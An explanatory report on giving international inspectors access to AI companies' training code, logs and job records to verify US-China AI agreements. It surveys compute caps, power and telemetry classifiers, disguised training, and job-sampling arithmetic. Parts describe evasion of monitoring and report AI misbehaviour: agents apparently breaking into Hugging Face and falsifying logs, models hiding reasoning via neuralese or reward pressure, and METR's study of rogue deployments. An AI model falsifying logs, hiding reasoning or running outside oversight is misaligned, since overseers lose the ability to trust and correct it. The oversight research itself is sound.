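# Giving international inspectors access to the code of AI training runs

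## What is code access, and what would inspectors use it for?

Code access is permission for inspectors to read the programs, configurations, job records and logs of a cluster of AI chips, with or without the right to run those programs. AI chips are processors designed for the arithmetic behind neural networks, and a cluster is a large group of them, often many thousands, connected by fast cables so they can work together. The idea comes from research on international agreements on AI. If the United States and China agreed to limit how they develop AI, each government would want to know what the other's clusters were doing, and one way to find out would be to send inspectors to read the code.

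This kind of checking is called verification. In *Verification of Frontier AI*, the UN Scientific Advisory Board describes it as the ability to attest to claims about how a developer builds and uses its systems, such as what went into a training run or how a model scored on safety tests, without compromising the system's security or its owner's secrets. The Board names four methods: human audits, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware features, and whistleblower protections. Code access mostly involves the audits and the records.

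Researchers call the party whose chips are inspected the prover and the party that checks them the verifier, two terms from computer security. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumes that the prover may gain from breaking the rules but will break them only if it can still look compliant. A verifier should therefore expect a prover that cheats to cooperate and hand over tidy records. Shavit's basic reason for inspecting code is that training a model for a useful purpose takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and the two runs differ at most in their code and data.

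### From repository to saved weights

A company training a large language model, a neural network that learns to predict text, keeps its code in a repository, a shared store of program files that records every earlier version and who changed it. Some files define the model's architecture, meaning how its layers of arithmetic fit together. Others contain the training procedure or prepare the data. An inspector who reads the repository can learn what methods the company has and, from the history, when each one appeared. But a big repository contains much abandoned and experimental code, and nothing in it proves that a given program ever ran.

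The particulars of one run sit in a configuration file. It gives the number of weights (the numbers that the model learns; whoever holds them and the code to run them can use the model), the amount of training text, the number of chips, and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as how large a correction the program makes at each step. From two of these entries an inspector can estimate the computation involved. A common rule of thumb for language models multiplies six operations by the number of weights and by the number of tokens, the word fragments that make up the training text. With 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens the result is

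6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

An engineer then submits the program and its configuration to the job scheduler, the software that allocates a cluster's chips among users. For each job, the scheduler records who submitted it, the command that launched it, how many chips it used and for how long. The inspector can check the configuration file against this record. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic figure for Nvidia's H100, the example run needs about 4.2 million chip-hours, or 17 days on 10,000 chips. If the scheduler recorded 35 days on those chips, the inspector would need an explanation. Crashes, slow cables or a botched start might account for the difference, or the run might have used a different configuration from the one the inspector was shown.

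Software on each server can list the programs running at that moment and show how hard each chip is working, so an inspector in the machine room can compare what a rack is running with the scheduler's record. A person could learn very little from reading the chips' memory directly, because it contains billions of numbers that change at every step of training.

The logs that the program writes during the run are more useful. They record the model's error on its training text at each step, the processing speed, and every crash and restart. An inspector can use them to check how much text the run has processed and whether its progress looks like that of the declared model. A sudden jump in the error may mean that someone changed the data or the settings partway through.

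The program also periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, so that a crash doesn't wipe out weeks of work. An inspector can estimate the number of weights from the checkpoint's size without opening it, since 100 billion weights at two bytes each take up about 200 gigabytes. The times of successive checkpoints should also match the logs. Shavit proposes that the prover keep the checkpoints, training data and hyperparameters together as a "training transcript", so that a verifier could check whether the recorded training produces the recorded weights.

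All of this describes pre-training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. In post-training, the company changes the pre-trained weights further, either with curated examples of good answers or with reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and the training procedure strengthens whatever scored well. Pre-training and post-training both count as training because both change the weights. Inference uses fixed weights to produce outputs, as when a chatbot answers a user. Training and inference can be hard to tell apart from what the chips are doing, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating attempts, which is ordinary inference. The difference is easier to find in source code that isn't meant to deceive, because a training program contains a step that updates the weights.

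### The rules an agreement might set

What an inspector looks for depends on the rule. The simplest rule caps training computation, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications that a chip performs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training the most powerful models of 2024 took roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. The example run, at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would fall below a cap set at that level. The paper also considers a licence rule, under which any run without prior approval is a violation.

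A cap on computation doesn't stop methods from improving, and better methods get more capability from the same number of operations. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore combines FLOP thresholds with limits on dangerous AI research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines 28 ways to gain confidence that parties respect such limits. Counting operations won't show whether they do, so a person or program has to read the training code and judge whether its method is new and whether it matters for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

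Other rules require tests before deployment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a duty to test how far each frontier model would widen access to weapons of mass destruction, and to deal with any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment. The verifier needs to know that the tests ran properly and that the tested model is the one the public later uses. Rules can also be combined. In one of Shavit's examples, a company that uses more than X FLOP of reinforcement learning to teach a model to write code must not train that model past a score of Y on benchmark Z.

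Baker and colleagues argue that although these rules vary, checking them requires much the same work from the verifier, who must identify the models, data and code that the prover used and then run the desired tests on them. Whether a given rule reduces the danger is a separate question that inspectors can't answer by reading code.

### Three questions for the verifier

Verification usually starts with a declaration. Mauricio Baker, who also led the 2025 report, describes the nuclear version in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023): states report the amounts and locations of their nuclear material, and international inspectors regularly visit the declared sites to check those reports. In AI, the declaration would cover workloads, meaning any jobs that run on AI chips, including pre-training, post-training, experiments and answering users' requests. Baker and colleagues break the verifier's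 task into parts, which can be summarized as three questions.

Another question is whether the declared workloads are what the prover says they are. The verifier must first establish that the declaration is accurate, meaning that the model came from the stated code and data, and then that the declared work obeys the rule. Code access is more directly relevant to this question than to the others, because the code is a large part of what the prover has declared.

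Inspectors would also want to know whether anything else ran on the declared chips, because a company could describe ten jobs truthfully and leave out an eleventh. Baker and colleagues address this with compute accounting, in which the verifier adds up the chip-hours of all the workloads it has confirmed and checks whether the remaining chip-hours would be enough for a violation. Scheduler records help with this if they are complete.

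To determine whether undeclared chips exist, inspectors need sources such as chip sales records, satellite images, electricity data and informants. They can't determine this by reading the code of a declared cluster.

All three need an answer, because a prover that wants to cheat will pick the weakest point. Baker and colleagues say the overall chance of catching a violation is about equal to the lowest of the chances at each separate check. Suppose, to use invented figures, that inspectors would expose a false declaration 95 times in 100 and an unreported job 90 times in 100, but a hidden cluster only 30 times in 100. A prover that knows this will build the hidden cluster, and inspectors will have only a 30 per cent chance of catching it. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is approximate, since a prover might instead commit a small violation at each point and add them up. They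 also limit their analysis to large-scale activity, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for several months, so smaller projects may go undetected.

### How much the inspectors could see

"Access" can range from receiving a signed letter to working inside the laboratory. Each increase in access gives the verifier better evidence but also increases what the prover could lose.

The lowest level of access is a summary that the company writes itself. Scher gives the example of an attestation, signed by five or more employees from different divisions, that no banned research is under way or planned. It costs almost nothing, and the signatories might face prosecution for lying, as American executives do when they certify false accounts. But inspectors see only what the signatories choose to tell them, and Scher expects the attestation to fail against a highly competent adversary.

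Inspectors could also be given job records and logs. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, proposes that laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters produce tamper-evident records of chip use, which would show signs of any later alteration. A secretariat run by both governments would compare selected records with chip inventories and ask for closer access when the evidence suggested a breach. Scher describes a similar duty to keep notes, code changes and workload records and to hand over a selection on request. He thinks companies would accept this more readily than on-site auditors, but that it would prove less.

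At a higher level of access, inspectors read the source code on the company's premises. Wasil and colleagues propose visits in which an international team would interview key staff and check that a developer is running authorised code, perhaps by reviewing it. Scher suggests that an AI system could instead screen all of a company's production and research code and report only possible violations, though someone would have to make sure that the screening happens every time and that nobody has tricked the AI system.

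A right to run programs goes further than a right to read code, because inspectors can see what the code does as well as what it should do. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a recent test of this kind. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, put its own questions to Google's Gemini model without Google seeing the questions or AVERI seeing the weights. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. The test is encouraging, but Google took part willingly, and the arrangement still relied on trusting Google at certain points, which a rival government might well refuse to do.

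At the highest level of access, inspectors would see everything that a company researcher sees. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes whole-lab inspection, which would place American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies with read-only access to code, work logs, internal messages and data on chip use. The closest precedent Scher gives for permanent on-site auditors is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

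At each of these levels, the parties can withhold weights and users' data from inspectors. A person reading code and logs needs neither. Where inspectors may run programs, the weights can stay on the company's machines and inspectors can receive only the results, as in the Gemini test. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's Plan A, would open nearly all AI research to the public but still keep weights, some datasets and some hyperparameters in a database that no human may view directly. Withholding users' data would make some rules harder to enforce, though. To catch people who use an existing model to carry out banned research, Scher considers screening the content of users' requests and the model's answers, which would require software, if not a person, to go through that content.

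### How the idea developed

Researchers at first tried to avoid showing code to anyone. In Shavit's 2023 design, low-level software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The verifier would match these snapshots against the company's training transcript without seeing its models, data or hyperparameters. Shavit presented the design more as a list of unsolved problems than as a finished system.

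In 2024, Wasil and colleagues sorted ten verification methods into those that a state can use alone (such as satellites), those that need the inspected state's permission, and those that need special hardware. Visits to AI developers, with interviews, document audits and possibly code reviews, are in the second group. The paper also lists ways to defeat such visits, such as hiding the code or finishing the work in an organisation not registered as an AI developer.

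In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart found in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that most of the methods they surveyed would need years of research, but that greater access "can often substitute for these technical approaches". Their example of access was physical inspection of data centres, and code had a smaller part in the report. Temporary access to code would let a verifier learn what permitted workloads look like from outside, for example in their power use, and recognise them later without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart did not claim that reading code could itself provide much of the verification.

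By 2025, human inspection was a standard part of proposals for verifying international AI agreements. An Oxford survey, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), treats inspectors as a verification mechanism in their own right. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, a draft treaty clause, lists in-person inspectors alongside declarations of workloads and the re-running of those workloads at the inspectorate's own facility. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors but only three include re-running. Its categories have no separate entry for reviewing source code, which suggests that code review was only recently recognized as a separate method.

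The proposals for very broad access date from the summer of 2026. Scher's catalogue of checks on research appeared in June, Plan A in July and the proposal for whole-lab inspection in August. AI Frontiers makes the boldest claim, that inspectors could police detailed limits on AI development without new technology. It bases this claim on the records that AI companies already keep and on the precedent of American and Russian inspectors counting each other's warheads. It cites no trial of the method on an AI company.

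## What could inspectors learn from code that they cannot learn from outside?

Satellite photographs show where a large data centre stands, when its owner adds a building and roughly how much cooling equipment it has. Analysts can use them to estimate the site's capacity, but not to tell whether the chips inside are training a model, answering users or forecasting the weather.

Electricity use sets a tighter limit on how much computing a site could have done. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their servers and cooling, draw about 14 megawatts when busy, so a site that draws 3 megawatts can't be running all of them at full load. A verifier can use a month's consumption to calculate the largest number of operations the site could have performed. The total doesn't show how many jobs used the electricity or what they were for.

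A meter that takes several readings a second reveals more. In a big training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the whole site's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Inference has no common rhythm, because the mix of requests changes constantly. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) wrote a program that follows the training rhythm even when it drifts, and tested it on simulated readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 930 five-second samples of ordinary work. They found training easiest to recognise by the step that updates the weights. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used no extra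 sensor, only nine counters that Nvidia chips already report, such as temperature, memory use and power draw, which they read over 1,404 runs on nine models of chip.

| Study | Where the readings come from | Ordinary jobs | Hardest disguised jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power supply of a whole site (simulated) | At least 96% of training runs detected in five minutes, with 1% false alarms | As few as 27% of five-minute samples, but at least 87% of runs over a day |
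| Gargiulo and Kulp | Power cables of one chip | 97% sorted correctly into training, inference and non-AI work | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside the chip | 98.2% sorted correctly into training and other work | 43–87% |

A verifier should care most about the disguised jobs, since a government that breaks a treaty will try to hide it. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. In small-scale tests, the only disguise that evaded Kimpson and colleagues' program required 93 to 267 per cent more computation for the same result. However, their program detects a regular rhythm, so other equipment with a similar cycle can trigger it, and they haven't yet tested it on a real data centre. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator can't forge the counters, but preventing forgery would require tamper-resistant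 hardware.

Network traffic also gives clues about whether chips are training a model. Chips that train a model together must keep sharing their corrections to the weights, whereas a small group of chips can answer text requests while exchanging little data with the others. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which considers how cloud companies could help regulators, treats a customer's wish for a high-bandwidth network between many chips as a sign of planned large-scale training. It also warns that early workload classifiers may not be as accurate for frontier AI.

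The volume and timing of network traffic show which chips work together, but a verifier needs the prover's records to interpret the content of that traffic. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using network taps, devices that record or fingerprint passing data. The verifier would compare random samples of this data with records that the prover had committed to in advance, and could then trace each pass of data through a model to a particular machine and time. This is much stronger evidence than a power reading, but it already depends on access to the prover's records, even if software rather than a person reads them.

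Used alone, the outside signals mostly help to separate training from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this distinction may stop being a reliable boundary for rules, because models can now become more capable through longer computation when answering and through light retraining.

### Two jobs that look alike

Suppose a company runs two jobs, each on 2,000 chips for 30 days, or 1.44 million chip-hours. One job serves a chatbot. The other uses reinforcement learning to make a model better at programming, and spends most of its time on inference, generating 16 attempts at each task. If the two jobs also draw the same average power, a verifier who has only these figures cannot tell them apart.

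A fast meter might detect when the weights change. But Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on chosen examples), and Kimpson and colleagues simulated only pre-training and fine-tuning, so their detection rates may not hold for reinforcement learning.

An inspector can tell the two jobs apart from their configuration files. The chatbot's file specifies a finished checkpoint, a maximum answer length and the network address where requests arrive. The programming job's file specifies a starting checkpoint, a folder of tasks, the number of attempts at each, the size of the corrections to the weights and a folder for new checkpoints. The chatbot's log lists requests and response times, while the programming job's log might show the model's average score rising from 31 to 58 per cent over the month. The inspector can also read the reward function, the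 part of the source code that scores the attempts, to learn what the company was teaching the model to do. All this assumes that the files the inspector sees are the ones that ran.

### Using code to interpret the meter readings

Inspectors might not need to read code every week if they first have a period of temporary access, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, to learn how permitted jobs look from outside. The operator runs its most common permitted jobs, such as inference on its main chatbot model, while an inspector reads the code to confirm what is running and records power draw and network activity. This produces correctly labelled examples for training a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories. Afterwards, the inspector asks to see code again only if the readings differ from the pattern or the operator changes its main workloads.

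Labels from the actual cluster matter because a classifier can fail badly on machines unlike those it was trained on. When Rahman and Tajdari trained classifiers on a single type of consumer chip, accuracy on data-centre chips often fell below 50 per cent. But classifiers trained on eight of the nine chip models scored above 99 per cent on the ninth. A foreign cluster may differ in its software and AI models as well as its chips, and without access the verifier would have to guess all three.

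Scher and Thiergart rate this method as highly feasible within two years. They are most doubtful about classifiers built without code access, many of which they consider easy to fool. They argue that a state could disguise training as inference and tolerate the resulting 20 per cent slowdown. The 2026 experiments suggest a larger slowdown, at least for the disguises that researchers have tried, but a government that badly wanted a secret model might accept training that took twice as long.

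Some of their doubts remain even with access to the code. They don't know how stable a cluster's power and traffic patterns would be over time, inspectors would need to look at the code again after each major change of workload, and inspectors may struggle to be sure that they are seeing the true code. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised every disguise it had trained on but did much worse on the hardest new ones. A prover will supply examples of its permitted work but not of its cheating, so it is safer to use the classifier to flag unfamiliar activity than to prove that nothing is wrong.

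### Evidence for four possible rules

Outside signals come closest to being sufficient when inspectors are verifying a cap on training computation. If a site could not have performed 10²⁵ operations even at full speed, it hasn't broken a cap at that level. But a cluster of 10,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, passes 10²⁵ in 29 days, so inspectors soon need to know how the total divides into jobs. Suppose a company declares two runs of 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Each is below the cap, but if the later run began from the final checkpoint of the earlier one, the company has broken the cap by training a single model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Inspectors with access to the code could check this in the later run's configuration file, which names the starting checkpoint.

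Operation totals can also make an honest company look guilty. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, and Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. From outside, the extra operations could look like a hidden job. An inspector who reads the training code can see whether the program repeats calculations and estimate how many operations that adds.

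Limits on post-training are much harder to check from total chip-hours, because a small amount of post-training can change a model's abilities a great deal. If pre-training took 4.2 million chip-hours, post-training that used one per cent as much would take 42,000, or a little over four hours on 10,000 chips. A cluster might lose that much to crashes in a bad week. The configuration and logs would show which model the company started from, which tasks it trained the model on and how many updates it made. If the rule also caps the model's score on a test, somebody has to run the test as well as read the records.

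A third possible rule would ban AI systems from doing AI research on their own. From outside, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) designing an experiment looks like ordinary inference, and the experiment looks like an ordinary small training job. The evidence of who made the decisions is in the repository's history, the scheduler's records and the log of the agent's instructions and steps. An inspector could follow a few experiments from idea to result and look for where a person chose what to do next. The agreement would still have to define how much human direction is enough, because an engineer who approves 300 jobs a day with a click is only nominally in charge. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would keep agents' prompts and written reasoning open to inspection, and would confine agents that do AI research to monitored research data centres.

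Governments might also ban hidden reasoning. Many current models write out their reasoning in words before they answer, and people can read this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. Some researchers worry about designs in which a model would instead reason by passing numbers to itself, nicknamed "neuralese". A power meter can't distinguish the two, since both are inference. An inspector with access to the architecture code can look for a loop that feeds the model's internal numbers back into it without turning them into words.

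A company could also damage a model's readable reasoning without changing the architecture. If it rewards the model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to keep its real reasons out of the text. An inspector can check the code to see whether the reward function uses this written reasoning, known as the chain of thought. Several companies have reported training on chains of thought by accident, according to an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence by a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Those companies could have declared in good faith that they had not, and an inspector with the code might have corrected them. Reading code can't establish that a model's written reasons are its real ones, so researchers have to test that by experimenting on the model.

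### Dangers that no rule names yet

All these checks test compliance with existing rules. Negotiators will probably miss some dangers when they write those rules, because AI methods change quickly and researchers understand them poorly. An inspector who reads the training code might notice a risk that the rules don't cover, while one who may ask only about listed violations has little chance of doing so.

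For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR investigated whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but couldn't make them highly robust against countermeasures.

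According to the Planned Obsolescence essay, METR had to plan its argument in advance and show that each question bore on misalignment, the danger that an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. METR could ask about neuralese, and all four companies answered that they did not use such architectures, but it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them, and the companies could redact what they had shared. For months only a few people at METR could see and discuss everything, and many new considerations came up once they could talk to more colleagues. A friend of the essay's author compared the exercise to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors.

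METR adds that any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information, and that METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its working relationships. It stands by its conclusions and reports that the companies redacted nothing important to those conclusions, except where noted. METR did not review the companies' training code, so nobody knows what such a review would have added. Unlike METR, treaty inspectors would have a right to answers, but a rival government's lawyers would probably vet those answers at least as closely.

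Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China, would not rely on questions set in advance. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the group wants to delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until 2040. Under what the group calls "total research transparency", the two countries would let each other and the public see nearly all AI research. If either country disliked something it saw, the two would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

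In the plan's example, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 with continual learning, in which a model goes on learning after its release. Companies and nonprofits around the world notice quickly, which they could do even if no earlier treaty mentioned continual learning. At that point the case for a model's safety rests on tests done before release, so a model that picks up new abilities later would be a serious problem. But two governments could read the same code and disagree about whether to ban the method, and a critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan contains no procedure for settling such a dispute.

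The *AI 2040 transparency plan* also argues that openness would change what companies try to do. A company would have little reason to develop neuralese if every rival could see and copy it. If only government auditors could see the work, the company could still hope for an advantage over its rivals, and would have a motive to persuade the auditors that the method was safe. The plan admits that researchers might avoid studies that could embarrass their employers, and that leading companies would probably resist losing their secrets. The METR staff member likes the idea but expects that governments will most likely have to settle for a narrower system based on outside auditors. The essay predicts that such a system could still achieve a great deal.

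### When limits on computation are enough

A government might prefer to avoid code inspections by choosing simpler rules. Wasil and colleagues think states may be much more willing to agree on rules they can reliably verify. The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists the amount of computation, and how it is divided between training and inference, among the things verifiers can check now or in the near future.

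Inspectors could verify some agreements without seeing the code. They can check a limit on the number of chips by counting them, and they can confirm from the power supply that a site is switched off. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* includes an option called "Shut it all down", a ban on AI research that needs large amounts of computation, which governments could enforce through declarations and physical inspections. Scher and Thiergart think that limiting the data that flows between small groups of chips could rule out large training runs while permitting text inference. Inspectors need the code when an agreement permits some training and forbids other training on the same chips.

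More efficient methods also weaken the simple limits over time. Suppose that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁴, which 10,000 H100s could perform in under four days. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but a lower cap would cover more harmless projects and require checks on more small clusters. They would also need to know how fast the methods were improving, and the best evidence of that is in the companies' code and experimental results. They could instead restrict research on the methods themselves, but enforcing that would also require access to the code.

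How much this matters depends on whether better methods still need large clusters. Readers debated this in the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A. One thought that researchers would probably discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another estimated that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. A third guessed that heavy restrictions on the supply of computation could gain 15 to 30 years even if research on methods continued. If modest hardware is enough, neither limits on chips nor reading the code on large clusters will help much, because the work can move elsewhere. Limits on chips will hold for longer if progress depends on scale, and many of the important experiments will then run on large clusters, where inspectors could read the code.

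## How would an inspection work, step by step?

Nobody has yet published a manual for inspecting the code of a rival country's AI companies. The fullest outline is whole-lab inspection, a plan to place American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's AI companies. AI Frontiers published it as a guest commentary in August 2026. Inspectors would have read-only access, so they could open files but not change them or launch jobs. The commentary compares this to having a chief information security officer's view of the company without an operator's powers.

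Besides reading the company's records, inspectors could walk through the data centre, examine the equipment by hand, work alongside researchers and question them. No team could read all the code, logs and messages, so AI agents would search them for possible violations and pass what they found to a person. The agents could be the company's own or outside ones the inspectors trust.

AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most computation and check whether those jobs are research into making models more capable. Inspectors could also limit how long AI agents work unattended, monitor how much computation the company uses to run models for itself, and measure a model's abilities before and after post-training.

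### Untested assumptions

The AI Frontiers commentary gives good reasons to expect plenty of records. Companies save logs of experiments to keep track of their chips and research, and it reports that most also record employees' screens and keystrokes, partly as training data. It concludes that finding prohibited training "may be largely trivial" and that companies could probably open their records to inspectors by granting read-only access, but both claims are still assumptions.

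The first claim depends on the companies' monitoring being complete. Companies built these systems to keep track of their own staff and software, and a company cheating on its government's orders could switch them off for the secret project. Even an honest company may have gaps in its monitoring. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that outsiders need to examine whether a company's monitors cover all its deployments. Logs can also be false. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety exercise in July 2026 and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs.

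In the autumn of 2026, American companies began to let outside evaluators work inside them, which provides some evidence on the second claim. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR about a month after the company promised stronger outside assessment. So a willing company can grant access quickly. But Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture stay off limits. A treaty inspector checking a ban on hidden reasoning would need to see the architecture.

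OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. OpenAI said the four organizations assessing it would receive source code, checkpoints, training data and other internal resources "based on what each evaluation needs" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). One of the four is Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on each request for more access and may ask for redactions. Transluce says this is not comparable to an employee's access. A researcher told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was pleased that the assessments were happening but judged that they fell short of what OpenAI's chief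 executive had pledged (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

The companies chose and invited all these evaluators. Under a treaty, governments could order companies to admit inspectors. Someone would still have to negotiate what the inspectors may examine, and foreign inspectors would probably face more exceptions. China's rules for public AI services are a partial precedent, since they let regulators inspect training data and algorithms. But The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* points out that the rules give no outside evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory.

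### From declaration to appeal

Suppose a company has a cluster of 10,000 chips. In a 30-day month, the cluster can provide 7.2 million chip-hours, and the company's staff and software submit 50,000 jobs.

The month's inspection starts with a declaration. For each job, the company lists who or what submitted it, the program and configuration, the number of chips, the start and end times, and a line about its purpose. It also hands over fingerprints of the files, so that it can't replace them later without being detected. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* calls a similar list a manifest and treats its contents only as claims by the party being inspected. Inspectors add up the declared chip-hours and compare the total with 7.2 million, allowing for idle time and repairs.

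Inspectors choose which jobs to examine only after the company's declaration is final, so that the company cannot predict their choice. They pick some jobs for their large size, some at random, and some because of a tip or an unusual meter reading.

For each chosen job, an inspector opens the configuration and the version of the code that the job used. Suppose one job's declared purpose is "evaluation, maths", and it ran on 256 chips for 60 hours, or 15,360 chip-hours. The configuration names a finished model and a test of 5,000 questions, which should take an hour or two at most on that many chips. In the logs, the inspector finds that the job saved a new checkpoint every nine minutes, about 400 in all, although there is no reason to save new weights during an evaluation.

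The innocent explanation is that an engineer copied the label from an earlier job and forgot to change it. To check this, the inspector separately asks the engineer and a colleague who used the results what the job was for. Interviews are among the simplest mechanisms that Scher and Thiergart list, and Article IX of the draft treaty from *If Anyone Builds It* would extend them to people who used to work on research that the treaty bans.

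How useful an interview is depends partly on its conditions. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the company must be involved before any substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reported. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews. An engineer whose government ordered the cheating would need stronger protection than privacy. *Article X* of the same draft treaty would cancel any secrecy contract that stops people from reporting violations, and would require governments to offer asylum to people who report them and to their families.

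If the answers don't explain the checkpoints, the inspectors must decide whether they have found a violation. The *system overview* warns that a mismatch in the records doesn't reveal its cause, which might be an evasion, a hardware fault or a mistake by the checking software. A verifier that calls every fault a violation will soon wreck the agreement, but cheats will learn to make their violations look like faults if it accepts every excuse. The draft recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are common, and agreeing on a series of increasingly intrusive disclosures that ends in a verdict of error or malice. In the maths example, the inspectors might ask first for the launch command, then for details of the checkpoints, and finally for a supervised re-run of part of the job.

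The company, or its government, then needs somewhere to appeal. When Transluce and OpenAI disagree, the dispute goes to a contact at OpenAI, then to its executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That may work for a pilot project, but a foreign government won't accept its opponent's committee as the final judge. METR has more independence as an evaluator at Anthropic, which can't veto its findings. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover.

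*Article X* would let a majority of an international executive council order the most intrusive step, a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. Both the accused country and its accuser would have to approve the team, and no country would face more than 20 such inspections a year. The searches make sense for chips, which are bulky, but would do little to protect digital evidence, since an engineer can delete a checkpoint in seconds. Inspectors would therefore depend on records and fingerprints collected before the challenge.

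### How many jobs to open

Reading the code of 50,000 jobs a month is impractical, so the chance of catching a violation depends on which jobs the inspectors pick. If they draw a share *s* of the jobs at random, any one prohibited job has a chance of 1 − *s* of escaping. All *k* prohibited jobs escape with a chance of about (1 − *s*)ᵏ, so the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

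If inspectors draw 2,000 of the 50,000 jobs (4 per cent) at random and 20 of the 50,000 are prohibited, the chance of finding at least one prohibited job is 1 − 0.96²⁰, or about 56 per cent. The chance would be only 4 per cent if there were a single prohibited job, and 98 per cent if there were 100. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of 20, inspectors would have to open about 7,000 jobs.

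The formula assumes that an inspector who opens a prohibited job always recognises it. If inspectors recognise only half of the prohibited jobs they open, the 56 per cent falls to 33 per cent.

Inspectors can do much better by opening the largest jobs first. Suppose the secret project needs a million chip-hours and the company divides it into 20 jobs of 50,000 chip-hours each. The whole cluster has only 7.2 million chip-hours that month, so at most 144 jobs can be that large. Inspectors who open the 144 largest jobs are certain to open all 20 prohibited ones, with a fourteenth of the work of the random sample.

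The company could respond by splitting the project into smaller jobs, but that gives a random sample more jobs to hit. Suppose the inspectors still open 2,000 jobs, made up of the 500 largest and 1,500 drawn at random from the rest. Every job above 14,400 chip-hours must be among the 500 largest. To stay below that size, the company has to split its million chip-hours into at least 70 jobs, and the random draw then has an 88 per cent chance of hitting at least one of them.

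| Prohibited work | 2,000 jobs at random | 500 largest and 1,500 at random |
|---|---|---|
| 20 jobs of 50,000 chip-hours | 56% | 100% |
| 70 jobs of about 14,300 chip-hours | 94% | at least 88% |
| 3 jobs of 14,000 chip-hours | 12% | at least 9% |

In the last row of the table, three jobs of 14,000 chip-hours each add up to 42,000, enough for the small round of post-training in the earlier example. This is worrying because neither selection method is likely to find them. Looking at the largest jobs first works well for rules about big training runs, but to find small, dangerous runs, inspectors need other leads, such as the declared starting checkpoint, a tip from an employee or software that screens every job.

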